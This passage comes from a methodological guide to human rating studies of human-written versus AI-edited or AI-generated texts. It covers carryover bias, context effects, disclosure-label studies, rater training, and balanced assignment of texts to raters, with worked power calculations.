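Here δ is the carryover gap. The pooled estimate, which uses both texts, is the average of the two differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tau + (\tau+\delta)\right] = \tau + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$$

Pooling therefore adds half the gap to the effect. If tiredness lowers every second rating by 3 points, then *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>E</sub> are both −3, the gap is zero and the pooled estimate is unbiased, even though there is plenty of carryover. Consistency pressure is different, because it pulls the second rating up after a good text and down after a poor one. Suppose it moves the second rating 0.8 points towards the first:

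| Order | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, then edited | 60 | 64 − 0.8 = 63.2 |
| Edited, then human-written | 64 | 60 + 0.8 = 60.8 |

The first texts differ by 4 and the second texts by 2.4. The pooled estimate is 3.2, which is 20% below 4 and matches the shrinkage assumed earlier, and the gap is −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6. The bias remains even though half the raters saw each order. Balancing the order removes effects that are equal in both orders, such as tiredness, but does not change the gap.

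Liu and Zhang also recommend calculating the difference between versions separately for first and second texts, then averaging the two results with equal weight. A regression can do this if it includes the version, the position and their interaction, with standard errors that account for correlation between scores from the same rater. When each order has the same number of raters, a simple average of each rater's own difference gives the same estimate. If dropouts leave 300 raters in one order and 180 in the other, the two estimates differ, and the simple average includes part of any general drift in scores from the first text to the second.

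### Why a carryover test can't settle the matter

Liu and Zhang show that it is a bad procedure to compare the difference between the first texts with the difference between the second texts, and pool the data if the two don't differ significantly. They give two reasons.

One problem is low power, meaning that the test has little chance of finding a gap that exists. Testing for a gap amounts to adding each rater's two scores and comparing the totals between the two orders. Subtracting one of Ana's scores from the other cancels her leniency, but adding them doubles it from +12 to +24. In the 480-rater study, the variance of a rater's total is 4 × 144 + 2 × 25 + 2 × 225 = 1,076, counting only the parts that don't cancel across the study. With 240 raters per order, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 1,076/240), or 3.0 points, while that of the pooled effect is √(500/480 + 1.20), or 1.5.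 A gap would have to be about 8.4 points, more than twice the size of the effect, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would detect the gap of 1.6 points only about 8% of the time, and it gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no gap.

Real data look much the same. Using the group in the original welfare study that saw both wordings, Liu and Zhang calculate that the first answers alone could detect an effect of 0.20 points on the three-point scale with 80% power, while the smallest detectable carryover gap was 0.34 points. When they created a gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen one of the two orders, the test still did not detect it. A study big enough for the test to be useful is usually also big enough to detect the effect from first answers alone, so the researcher doesn't need to pool the answers.

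The other reason is that choosing an estimate by a test distorts its confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. In the procedure Liu and Zhang examine, the researcher pools the answers if the test finds no gap, uses only the first answers if it finds one, and reports the ordinary interval either way. With the welfare study's figures and no true gap, that interval contains the true effect only 92.4% of the time, because the test and the first-answer estimate share data. If chance makes the difference in the first answers too large, the test is more likely to find a gap between it and the difference in the second answers, and the researcher then reports the estimate that is too large.

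A coverage shortfall of under three percentage points is tolerable. But when there is a real gap of 0.19 points on the three-point scale, the test usually fails to detect it, so the researcher pools the data and the interval contains the true effect only 43.3% of the time. Adding raters lowers coverage further at first, because it narrows the interval around the wrong value. Coverage recovers only when the sample is so large that the test nearly always rejects and the researcher rarely pools.

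### How large a gap can a result survive?

Liu and Zhang suggest that researchers instead report how big the gap would have to be to change the conclusion. If the gap were δ, the corrected estimate would be the pooled estimate minus δ/2, with the same standard error. Let *t* be the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. For a result that is significant at the 5% level, the smallest gap that would make it non-significant, as a multiple of the estimate, is

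$$2\left(1-\frac{1.96}{|t|}\right)$$

Suppose the 480-rater study gives a pooled estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1.5. Then *t* is 2.67 and the formula gives 2 × (1 − 0.735), or about 0.53. A gap of 0.53 × 4 = 2.1 points would be enough to bring the estimate down to the 5% significance threshold, since subtracting half the gap (about 1.06) leaves 2.94, which is 1.96 standard errors above zero. The carryover test would detect a gap of that size about 11% of the time, so passing it would give the researcher very little reassurance.

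Whether 0.53 is high enough depends on what gaps are plausible. In eight political science papers with significant pooled results, Liu and Zhang found that the absolute value of the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the effect, while the gap needed to overturn the result averaged 1.17 times the effect. The invented result is fairly fragile by comparison, and two of the eight papers had average gaps of about 0.7, above 0.53.

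Only a gap that inflates the pooled estimate can overturn a significant result. Consistency pressure shrinks the estimate, so correcting for it would make the estimate larger. A researcher whose main concern is consistency pressure can therefore be reasonably confident that editing helps, but less confident about how much. This reasoning doesn't hold if the concern is that raters spotted the AI-edited texts and rewarded or punished them, because demand effects can bias the estimate in either direction.

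The formula applies to studies with two texts per rater. In a set of six, a rater's last score may contain carryover from five earlier texts, so there is no single gap to put into the formula. For survey experiments with multiple conditions, Liu and Zhang pair the first measurement with each later one and average the gaps, but they don't offer an exact correction for these designs.

Researchers can always run a first-text analysis, which uses only the first text each rater saw. If 100 raters in the running example start with each version, their first ratings form the one-text-per-rater study in the table of standard errors, with a standard error of 3.0. This needs no extra ratings, but the researcher has to randomise which version comes first, record the order, and give everybody the same warm-up text, if there is one. The instructions also mustn't mention AI, because a first-text analysis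 can't correct for guessing that began before the first text.

The researcher should choose the main analysis before seeing the data, and report both. If the mixed analysis gives 4 and the first texts give 1, the difference could easily be due to chance, because the second estimate is so imprecise. Switching to whichever number looks better would bring back the problem of the two-step test.

### When raters should see only one version

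Separate groups are most clearly needed in studies of labels, because the text has to stay the same while the label changes. A person who reads the same poem twice, once labeled as a poet's work and once as ChatGPT's, will notice that one label is false. Showing each person two different poems with different labels avoids this problem but makes the hypothesis obvious. A before-and-after design, in which people rate a poem, are told an AI wrote it and rate it again, mostly measures how they think they should respond to being told.

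The experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* gave different people different information about the same writing, and found that disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the paper, describes the many ways the researchers tried to remove the penalty. They changed the style and the characters, asked readers to judge logic instead of art, and praised the AI's abilities beforehand. None of these changes reliably helped, and neither did saying that a person had used AI as a tool. Because the text is the same within each comparison, a researcher can add many such variations and still know that the text isn't causing the difference in ratings.

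Separate groups are less of a disadvantage here than in a comparison of versions, because each text appears under both labels, so its own deviation and its item level both cancel. Leniency, taste and noise remain. A 6.2% drop from the running example's rating of 60 would be 3.7 points. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 450 raters per label, if each reads one text and tastes for labels vary as much as tastes for versions.

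A study can also vary the label and the true author at once. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports on an experiment published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, in which 1,682 adults each read one of six stories. People wrote three of the stories and ChatGPT wrote three, and the labels were sometimes false. Readers rated the AI stories higher for quality and engagement, but they also preferred stories they believed a person had written, regardless of who wrote them. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier study with a similar result for labels, although its AI stories were not quite as good as the human ones.

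The six stories give stronger evidence about labels than about authors. Each story could carry either label, so the result for labels rests on hundreds of readers, while the result for authors rests on three texts of each kind. With the running example's text variance, three matched pairs would leave a standard error of √(2 × 36/3), or 4.9 points, even with unlimited readers. The same team switched designs to test whether people could tell human stories from AI ones. Another 905 people each read two stories on one theme and picked the one they thought a human wrote, a task that requires seeing both. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

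Showing each rater only one label reduces guessing, but a reader who sees "written by AI" at the top of a story may still suspect that the study is about the label. One way to check is to measure behaviour as well as opinions. Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story with one of the two labels and asked how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered people's assessments of the story. It didn't change how long they spent reading or how much they would give to finish, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. So either the penalty is real but too weak to affect behaviour, or some readers gave the answer they thought proper.

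Separate groups also make sense without labels, when seeing one version would affect how a rater judges the other. A rater who reads a draft and then its AI edit will notice what changed and judge the changes, so the running example gives each rater texts from different briefs. Raters can't unlearn instructions on recognising AI writing, so the untrained condition needs its own raters or has to come first. Jordan and colleagues would also be wary of repeated measurement on very sensitive subjects, where people feel more pressure to give a respectable answer. Sometimes a researcher wants naive readers. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues randomly assigned 380 people to read either an AI story or a human one, so they read it as most people read a story, without another version to compare.

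A study that shows each rater only one version can gain a little precision by having everyone rate the same baseline text first. Harsh raters will tend to score the baseline low, and the analysis can adjust for that. Raters don't see the texts in opposite orders, because they all start with the baseline, though it could still affect reactions to one version more than to another. With 300 raters, one baseline text would lower the standard error only from 3.0 to about 2.8, because a single score is a noisy measure of leniency. Even five baseline texts would leave it above 2.5.

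Giving each rater several texts under the same label helps more when the study tests labels. With 300 raters split between two labels, giving each rater six texts instead of one would reduce the standard error from 2.3 to 1.7. Six stories in a row marked "AI" may tire a rater more than six marked "human", so the first-text analysis is worth reporting in label studies too.

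## How the other texts a rater sees change the ratings

A rater who reads six texts judges each one partly against the other five, so the same text can get different scores in two studies with equally careful raters. A context effect is a change in a text's rating caused by the other texts in the set. Context effects come in several kinds, and some distort a comparison of human and AI writing much more than others.

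### The text that came just before

The previous text can raise or lower the rating of the next one. In a contrast effect, a muddled text makes the next one seem clearer, and an excellent text makes the next one seem worse. In assimilation, the new score stays too close to the last one, as it also does when raters feel pressure to be consistent.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found signs of both. Using existing crowdworker judgments, they tested whether a worker's last answer predicted the next one after controlling for the correct answer. In two tasks with only two labels, workers who had just used one label were less likely to use it again, once the researchers excluded those who had given every item the same label. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one kind the other kind is due. Raters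 who guess which texts are AI-generated could easily make that mistake.

Ratings of translations on a 100-point scale moved the other way. Translations that followed a high-scoring one (in the top third) scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. In the running example, 0.18 standard deviations of a rater's own scores is about 3.4 points, which is nearly as large as the whole effect of AI editing.

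That figure is rough because it doesn't adjust for the quality of the second translation. The regression that does adjust for it implies a gap of only about 0.07. This is probably too low, because the regression measures quality by the workers' average scores, which contain the same bias.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order. This leaves very little bias in a comparison of averages. In the example's mixed set, an edited text can follow two human-written texts but only one other edited text, so the text before it is slightly worse on average. Even if each one-point difference in the previous score moved a rating by a fifth of a point, as it did among workers rejected for poor work in the translation study, the 4-point effect would shrink by only about 0.1 points. With two texts per rater, it would shrink by about 0.4 points, because the previous text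 is always the other version.

Random order also helps with drift, the change in people's ratings as they work through a set of texts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed the labels that 908 Americans gave to batches of 50 tweets. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect that tiredness or boredom caused the decline. They couldn't test for contrast or assimilation, because everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order.

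### Stretching the scale to fit the set

Random order doesn't help when the whole set changes what a score means. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Parducci developed in the 1960s, describes how this happens. It holds that people compromise between two habits: they spread the scale evenly over the range of things they see, and they try to use each part of the scale equally often. Pollock, in *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, writes the compromise as

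$$J = wR + (1-w)F,\qquad R=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{rank}-1}{N-1}$$

Here *s* is how clear the text seems to the rater, *R* is its place in the range, and *F* is its place in the ranking of the *N* texts, counting from the worst. The weight *w* is about 0.5 in experiments. Suppose a text has a clarity of 64, and a rater uses the part of the scale from 40 to 80. The table places this text in three invented sets.

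| Clarity of the other five texts | *R* | *F* | *J* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 44, 48, 52, 80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 68 |
| 40, 68, 72, 76, 80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 56 |
| 10, 44, 48, 52, 80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 71 |

The same text scores 12 points lower among strong texts than among weak ones. In the last row, replacing the 40 with a 10 raises the text's score from 68 to 71 and brings the other texts' scores closer together, because a difference of 4 points is now a smaller part of the range. A researcher who adds a very poor AI-generated version to a study of editing may therefore find a smaller difference between the drafts and the edits.

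Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, tested the theory by randomising which set each rater saw. Undergraduates rated the performance of imaginary students from their exam scores. Every set that gave two scores per student included the same forty students, plus 120 others who were mostly weak or mostly strong. These forty got higher ratings when most of the others were weak. The pattern suggested that raters formed the same impression of each student whichever set they saw, but turned it into a different number.

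The set of students also changed how the two exams seemed to combine. For students who had done well in the first exam, the second mattered less when most of the set were weak and more when most were strong. A study of texts could go wrong in the same way. AI editing may appear to help poor drafts more than good ones because the raters had little of the scale left for good texts.

Exam scores are much simpler than prose, so these effects may be a different size for prose. Still, *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* cites a commentary that reports strong evidence that rank matters in related kinds of judgment.

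The theory predicts that a study can miss the effect of editing entirely if each rater reads several texts of only one version. Suppose one group reads six human-written texts and another reads the edited versions, each exactly 4 points clearer than its original. Each edited text has the same place in the range and ranking of its set as its original has in the other set, so the two groups would give identical scores. Real raters also bring standards from outside the study, so the effect is unlikely to vanish completely. If their standards shifted by a quarter of the difference between the sets, the estimate would be 3 points instead of 4. This 1-point bias would raise the design's total error from 2.3 to about 2.5.

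### Qualities that need a comparison

Raters can also lack a standard for judging a quality. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the one in good condition, though that difference alone was not significant (p = 0.1). Without a second dictionary for comparison, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, whereas a torn cover is plainly a defect.

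*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the same reversal in salary offers to two job candidates. One had written 70 programs in a special computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the one with more experience and $31,200 to the one with better grades. People who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the one with more experience and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

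A rater can mark down typos and clumsy sentences without seeing another text, but missing information is harder to notice. A reader of one guide to the electricity meter may not realise that it should explain the night rate until they see another guide that does. Rating texts alone may therefore favour smooth prose, while rating them together may favour completeness. Which version benefits from each method depends on the texts. Current AI writing is often both smooth and complete, while a human text may have typos but include a detail that nobody else thought of.

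Hsee and colleagues call the two situations separate and joint evaluation, and treat them as ends of a continuum. Rating options one after another, as with the running example's mixed set, is already partly joint because people remember the earlier ones. Hsee and colleagues also cite a finding that changing the range of options affected judgments only of unfamiliar things, which suggests that the other texts in a set would affect experienced editors' ratings less than casual readers' ratings.

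### GPT-2 stories, rated alone and beside human ones

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, showed how much the other texts a rater sees can change ratings of machine-written text. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. All the stories ended at a full sentence within 150 words. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. No worker took part in more than one experiment.

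In some experiments, each task showed the worker one story, and the stories were either all human-written or all written by GPT-2. In another, each task showed the human and GPT-2 stories for the same prompt, and the worker scored both. Karpinska and colleagues ran the human-only task on three days, so the table gives a range for it. Three English teachers also rated all 400 stories, starting with the human ones and rating the GPT-2 ones a week later.

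| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories alone | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, human stories beside GPT-2 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories beside human | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
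| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When crowd workers rated the stories separately, the gap in relevance between the human and GPT-2 stories was 0.02 to 0.27 points, depending on the day. When they rated the stories side by side, the gap was 0.79. The GPT-2 stories scored lower in the comparison, while the human stories scored no higher. This was probably because reading a human story on the same prompt made it obvious that the GPT-2 story had strayed from it. Grammar, which a reader can judge without a second story, showed no gap in either task.

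The teachers found large differences without seeing the stories side by side, but they had read 200 human stories before starting on GPT-2's, so they could compare the two from memory. They reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, and having to adjust again when they started the GPT-2 stories. Because all three read the human stories first, any drift in their scoring over the two weeks would contribute to the difference in ratings. Three teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork gave comparable results.

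The crowd workers had difficulty partly because some of them worked carelessly. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per task was under 40 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 seconds on GPT-2 stories.

These scores are out of date as a measure of AI writing, since GPT-2 often became incoherent within a paragraph. But because Karpinska and colleagues already knew that GPT-2's stories were worse, they could conclude that the side-by-side scores were more accurate. A researcher comparing good human prose with the output of a late-2026 model doesn't know in advance which is worse, so a wider gap between the scores isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

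Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, made a similar assumption. They expected readers to prefer larger GPT-3 models to smaller ones, and human stories to those of the smallest model but not the largest. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched only two of the five expected results, and put human stories significantly below those of the largest model. When people instead saw a fixed amount of writing from two systems and said how likely they were to prefer each, the results matched all five. This method lets readers decide for themselves how much a system's occasional failures matter, but matching all five expectations counts in its favor only if those expectations were right.

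Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also point out that averaging scores across raters assumes everyone has the same best and worst text in mind. They suggest showing raters an example of each for tasks that have clear ones, such as translation, but doubt that this is possible for stories.

### Training raters with examples

Researchers can give raters a standard of comparison before the ratings begin. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether this helps people recognise machine writing. Each of 780 crowdworkers read five stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and some by one model. Without training, they identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3.

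Another 1,170 workers received one of three short trainings before judging the GPT-3 texts. Accuracy was 52% after instructions on what to look for, 53% after practice on three pairs of human and machine texts, and 55% after practice on three single texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation. Only the single-text practice improved accuracy significantly, and only when stories, news and recipes were pooled.

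The examples also changed raters' reasons and confidence. Half of the reasons they gave concerned content, up from a quarter. The share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, so confidence grew much more than accuracy. Because GPT-3 dates from 2020, these percentages show little about how well people recognise text from current models. But practice texts are part of the context, so anyone who copies this training should expect raters to become more confident as well as slightly more accurate.

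For ratings of quality, the practice texts don't need to mention AI. In the running example, raters read only six texts, fewer than the teachers needed to settle on a scale. A researcher could first give everyone the same two practice texts, one clearly written and one muddled, without naming their sources. Raters would then have seen much of the range of quality before giving any score that counts. The report should include the practice texts, because a different pair could shift every score in the study.

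### A large study with a mixed pool

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the main current example of a mixed set. In the first of its five studies, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the participant's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their finished paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time.

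In a separate group of 10,017 readers, each person rated ten paragraphs drawn at random from a pool of 10,008. They scored each paragraph on 29 attributes of the writing and the writer. The researchers didn't tell them who wrote the paragraphs or mention AI. About ten readers rated each paragraph, for a total of 2.9 million ratings.

AI assistance changed the average on all 29 attributes. On 0-to-100 scales, it made paragraphs more informative (+23.4), clearer (+9.5) and more relevant (+8.7). The writers seemed more optimistic (+9.6), more confident (+7.8) and more extreme in their politics (+4.5), but less angry (−3.7). The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education category were 5.3 times as great with AI assistance. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, but including them didn't change the conclusions.

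"AI-assisted" here covers both generated and edited text. Across the 20 attributes with 0-to-100 scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI worked from only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had bullet points. It was 6.0 when the AI improved a finished paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. A single average for "AI" would hide that the change was about twice as large for generated text as for edited text.

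Röttger and colleagues found essentially the same effects after controlling for whether the previous paragraph was human-written or AI-assisted. The effects also kept the same direction in an analysis of only the first paragraph each reader rated.

Controlling for the previous paragraph's type is a weaker check than it sounds. In a random draw, that type is almost unrelated to the current paragraph's, so controlling for it would barely change the estimate even if it strongly affected ratings. A more useful test is whether the difference in ratings between human and AI-assisted paragraphs depends on the previous paragraph's type.

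The first-paragraph result, a first-text analysis, is better evidence. It makes it unlikely that the mixed set created the effects, but the set may still have made them larger or smaller, since the paper reports only that their direction held. With about 10,000 first paragraphs, the standard error for a typical attribute would be roughly half a point, so the data could also be used to estimate how much the effect sizes differ between first paragraphs and all paragraphs.

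Neither check covers a different mix of human-written and AI-assisted text. The pool was 45% human-written. If each reader's paragraphs were drawn at random, about four in five readers saw between three and six human-written paragraphs out of ten, and only about one in 400 saw none. The averages therefore describe readers who see the two kinds in similar numbers, and may not hold where nearly all the text is AI-assisted.

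Two later studies gave every reader the same mix of texts. Röttger and colleagues chose 400 pairs of paragraphs, each pair with a human version and an AI-assisted one. Half were the pairs whose versions had differed most in the earlier ratings, and half were those whose versions had differed least. Each reader got four paragraphs in random order, all on different proposals: one human and one AI-assisted paragraph from the large-difference pairs, and one of each from the small-difference pairs.

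In the trust study, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to give each paragraph's author, knowing that the sum would triple and the author could return some of it. On average, they gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more, with an advantage of 2.49 pence in pairs with a large difference and 0.58 pence in the others. In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers also saw an off-topic paragraph as a control, and stated their opinion before and after each text. AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale, and the whole advantage came from the pairs with a large difference.

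Each reader in these studies saw equal numbers of human and AI-assisted opinion paragraphs. This prevents chance differences in the mixture from affecting the comparison, but it also means the studies can't show whether the mixture affects ratings.

### Do several AI texts give each other away?

A rater who reads six AI texts may notice that they share the same opening, tidy structure and frequently used words, even if each text reads well alone. For example, Shan and colleagues found that "notably" is much more common in AI edits. A rater is unlikely to object to the word once, but may well notice it in the fourth text and start marking down texts that sound similar.

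The closest evidence from Röttger and colleagues is that ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied less than ratings of human paragraphs on 22 of the 29 attributes. For the writer's apparent confidence, the standard deviation was 20.5 points, compared with 24.1 for human paragraphs. Much of this reduction came from raising the lowest ratings. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the tenth percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the ninetieth percentile gained 2.6. Some of that difference could be regression to the mean, because a paragraph rated by ten readers can score low by chance.

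These results show that AI-assisted paragraphs make similar impressions, but not that anyone noticed or disliked the similarity. Readers might even find a uniform set easier to read. To find out how the similarity affects readers, a researcher has to vary how many AI texts people read and see whether the ratings of later ones fall.

### Choosing the mixture

A researcher can make up the sets in four main ways, and each answers a different question.

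| Composition | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All one version | How do people rate this kind of text when they see no other kind? |
| Fixed mixture | How do the versions compare for people who meet them in these proportions? |
| Random mixture | How do they compare on average over sets that vary by chance? |
| Side by side | Which text do people prefer when they can compare the two directly? |

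Showing each rater texts of only one version suits a study of readers who will see only one kind, such as customers of a company that has AI write all its help pages. But raters may adjust their scale to the texts they see, which makes a finding of no difference hard to interpret. Giving all raters the same warm-up texts helps, as does separately analyzing the ratings of each rater's first text.

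The best default for comparing versions is a fixed mixture, where every rater gets the same number of texts of each version. In the running example, everyone rates two of each. Every rater then contributes equally to each version's average, and no rater gets an unusually weak or strong mix. The proportions should resemble the situation the researcher wants to describe. If one in ten submissions to a magazine is AI-generated, a set that is one-third AI-generated gives the magazine's editors more practice at spotting such texts than they would normally get.

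When people guess who wrote each text, varying the number of AI texts at random keeps them from working out the last answers by counting. The online quiz Bot or Not, described in Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026), shows each visitor 15 positive hotel reviews drawn at random from 400, so a set can be all human, all AI or any mix of the two. By 20 July 2026, the quiz had 7,066 scored responses, with an average of 9.71 correct answers (64.8%). In February, the average was 60.7%, from 589 responses. Most of the new visitors arrived after a feature in the *Guardian*, and Lancaster University warns that people who choose to take a quiz don't represent the public.

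Simple random draws rarely produce extreme sets. If half of the 400 reviews are AI-generated, nearly nine in ten visitors see between 5 and 10 AI-generated reviews, and only about one in 20,000 sees all AI-generated reviews or none. A quiz of this size would probably produce no such set. Random draws therefore protect against visitors working out answers by counting, but they provide little evidence about readers who see only AI text.

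Showing raters two texts side by side suits studies of decisions that people make by comparing texts, such as an editor choosing between two drafts. It helps raters see qualities that need a comparison, as it did for the GPT-2 stories. It can also draw attention to differences that ordinary readers would never notice, and it makes it easier for raters to guess that the study is about AI.

### Randomising the share of AI text

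To test whether the mixture matters, the researcher should randomly assign each rater a share of AI text before drawing the texts. The researcher can then create as many sets with very high or very low shares as needed. All groups should read texts from the same pool, in a separate random order for each rater. The researcher should then test whether the difference in ratings between versions changes with the number of AI texts the rater had already read. Later texts shouldn't be counted, because they can't have affected the score unless raters could go back. Ratings of the first text should not depend on the share, so the researcher can use them to check that nothing else differs between the groups.

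Suppose 300 raters read six texts each, and the variances are the same as in the running example. Half the raters get five human-written texts and one edited text, and the other half get one human-written text and five edited texts. The variance of one rater's difference between versions is 2 × 25 + 225 × (1 + 1/5) = 320. The texts' own deviations cancel if both groups read the same texts equally often within each version. The change in the editing effect from one group to the other then has a standard error of √(2 × 320/150), or 2.1 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5.8 points, which is larger than the editing effect. Detecting a change of 2 points would take about 2,500 raters.

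Testing for sameness requires a different design, in which each rater reads five AI-generated or five human-written texts and then one target text of either kind. If AI texts are clearer on average, contrast will lower the score of any target that follows five of them. Noticing that AI texts are alike should lower the scores of AI targets only. The researcher therefore compares the drop for AI targets with the drop for human ones. With four groups of 75 raters, this comparison would have a standard error of √(4 × 394/75), or 4.6 points, where 394 is the variance from leniency, taste and noise. Detecting a 4-point difference with 80% probability would take about 3,100 raters in total.

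A positive result could also mean that an AI text seems unusually polished after five human ones. To check this, researchers could give some raters five AI texts from a different model than the one that wrote the target. If the drop is smaller for those raters, repeated patterns in one model's writing are the likelier explanation.

A cheaper start would be to reanalyse Röttger and colleagues' public data, which contain about 100,000 ratings of each attribute. The number of AI-assisted paragraphs that a reader had already seen varies by chance. Few readers saw an extreme mix of AI-assisted and human paragraphs, but if sameness has a strong effect, ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs should still fall gradually, relative to ratings of human ones, the more AI-assisted paragraphs a reader has already seen.

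## Assigning texts to raters and deciding how many of each

After choosing a mix of versions, a researcher has to decide which six of the 180 texts each rater reads. Drawing six at random for each person is simple, but about 16% of raters in the running example would get two versions of the same brief. Each text would get ten ratings on average, but one or two would probably get three or fewer, and a couple would get 18 or more.

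A better assignment follows four rules. No rater reads two versions of the same item, and every text gets about the same number of ratings. Each version appears equally often at each position in the reading order, so that any drift in ratings affects all versions alike. Raters also share enough texts for the researcher to tell a strict rater from one who happened to get weak texts.

### From a Latin square to 300 sets

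A Latin square is a grid in which every row and every column contains each symbol exactly once. Here the rows are raters, the columns are items and the symbols are versions.

| | Electricity meter | Boiled egg | State pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Human-written | AI-edited | AI-generated |
| Rater 2 | AI-edited | AI-generated | Human-written |
| Rater 3 | AI-generated | Human-written | AI-edited |

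Each rater reads every item once and every version once, and the three raters together cover all nine texts. If they all read the items in the same order, each version comes first for one rater, second for another and third for the remaining one.

The running example needs two texts of each version per rater, so each column holds a pair of briefs instead of one:

1. Shuffle the 60 briefs and cut the list into ten groups of six.
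2. Make three sets from each group. The first has briefs 1 and 2 human-written, 3 and 4 AI-edited, and 5 and 6 AI-generated. The other two sets rotate the versions as in the square.
3. Draw a random order for the six briefs and use it in all three sets of that group.
4. Give the 30 sets at random to the next 30 raters.
5. Repeat the whole procedure nine more times, with a fresh shuffle each time.

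Each round of 30 raters covers all 180 texts once, so ten rounds give every text ten ratings. Within a group, each position holds the same brief in all three versions. Across the study, 100 raters therefore read each version in each position, and an analysis of only the first text each rater reads compares versions of the same briefs. If a rater drops out, the software should give their set to a new one.

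The fresh shuffle in step 5 makes the briefs overlap between raters. If a researcher instead made the 30 sets once and gave each to ten people, raters in one group would share no briefs with raters in another. A group's scores might then be low because its raters were strict or because its briefs were difficult, and the data couldn't separate the two explanations. The researcher could still compare versions, because everybody reads all three, but couldn't reliably compare briefs. Reshuffling also gives each text different neighbours, so no text's score depends on one particular set.

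Random orders leave it to chance which text follows which. To balance this too, the researcher can number the texts in a set and start with the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. Adding one to every number (with 6 becoming 1) gives the next order, and repeating this gives six orders in all. Across the six, each text appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the other five once. This requires six raters for every set, so the study would need 360 raters instead of 300 and could shuffle the briefs only twice.

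### When one rater should read every version

The rule against repeats keeps raters from seeing what an editor changed. Translation researchers often break it deliberately, and *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason. Professional translators marked errors in 15 translations of each document into German and 13 into Chinese, including one human translation in each language. The number and severity of the errors determined each translation's score. Three people had rated every translation of the 181 documents, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by keeping only some of the ratings. They then calculated how often a second study would reproduce the direction of every significant difference in the first.

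Giving all translations of a document to the same rater, one at a time, made the results far more repeatable than an unrestricted assignment did, and for German it roughly doubled the chance of agreement. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, as the running example does, helped less. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) adopts the same-rater assignment from Riley and colleagues.

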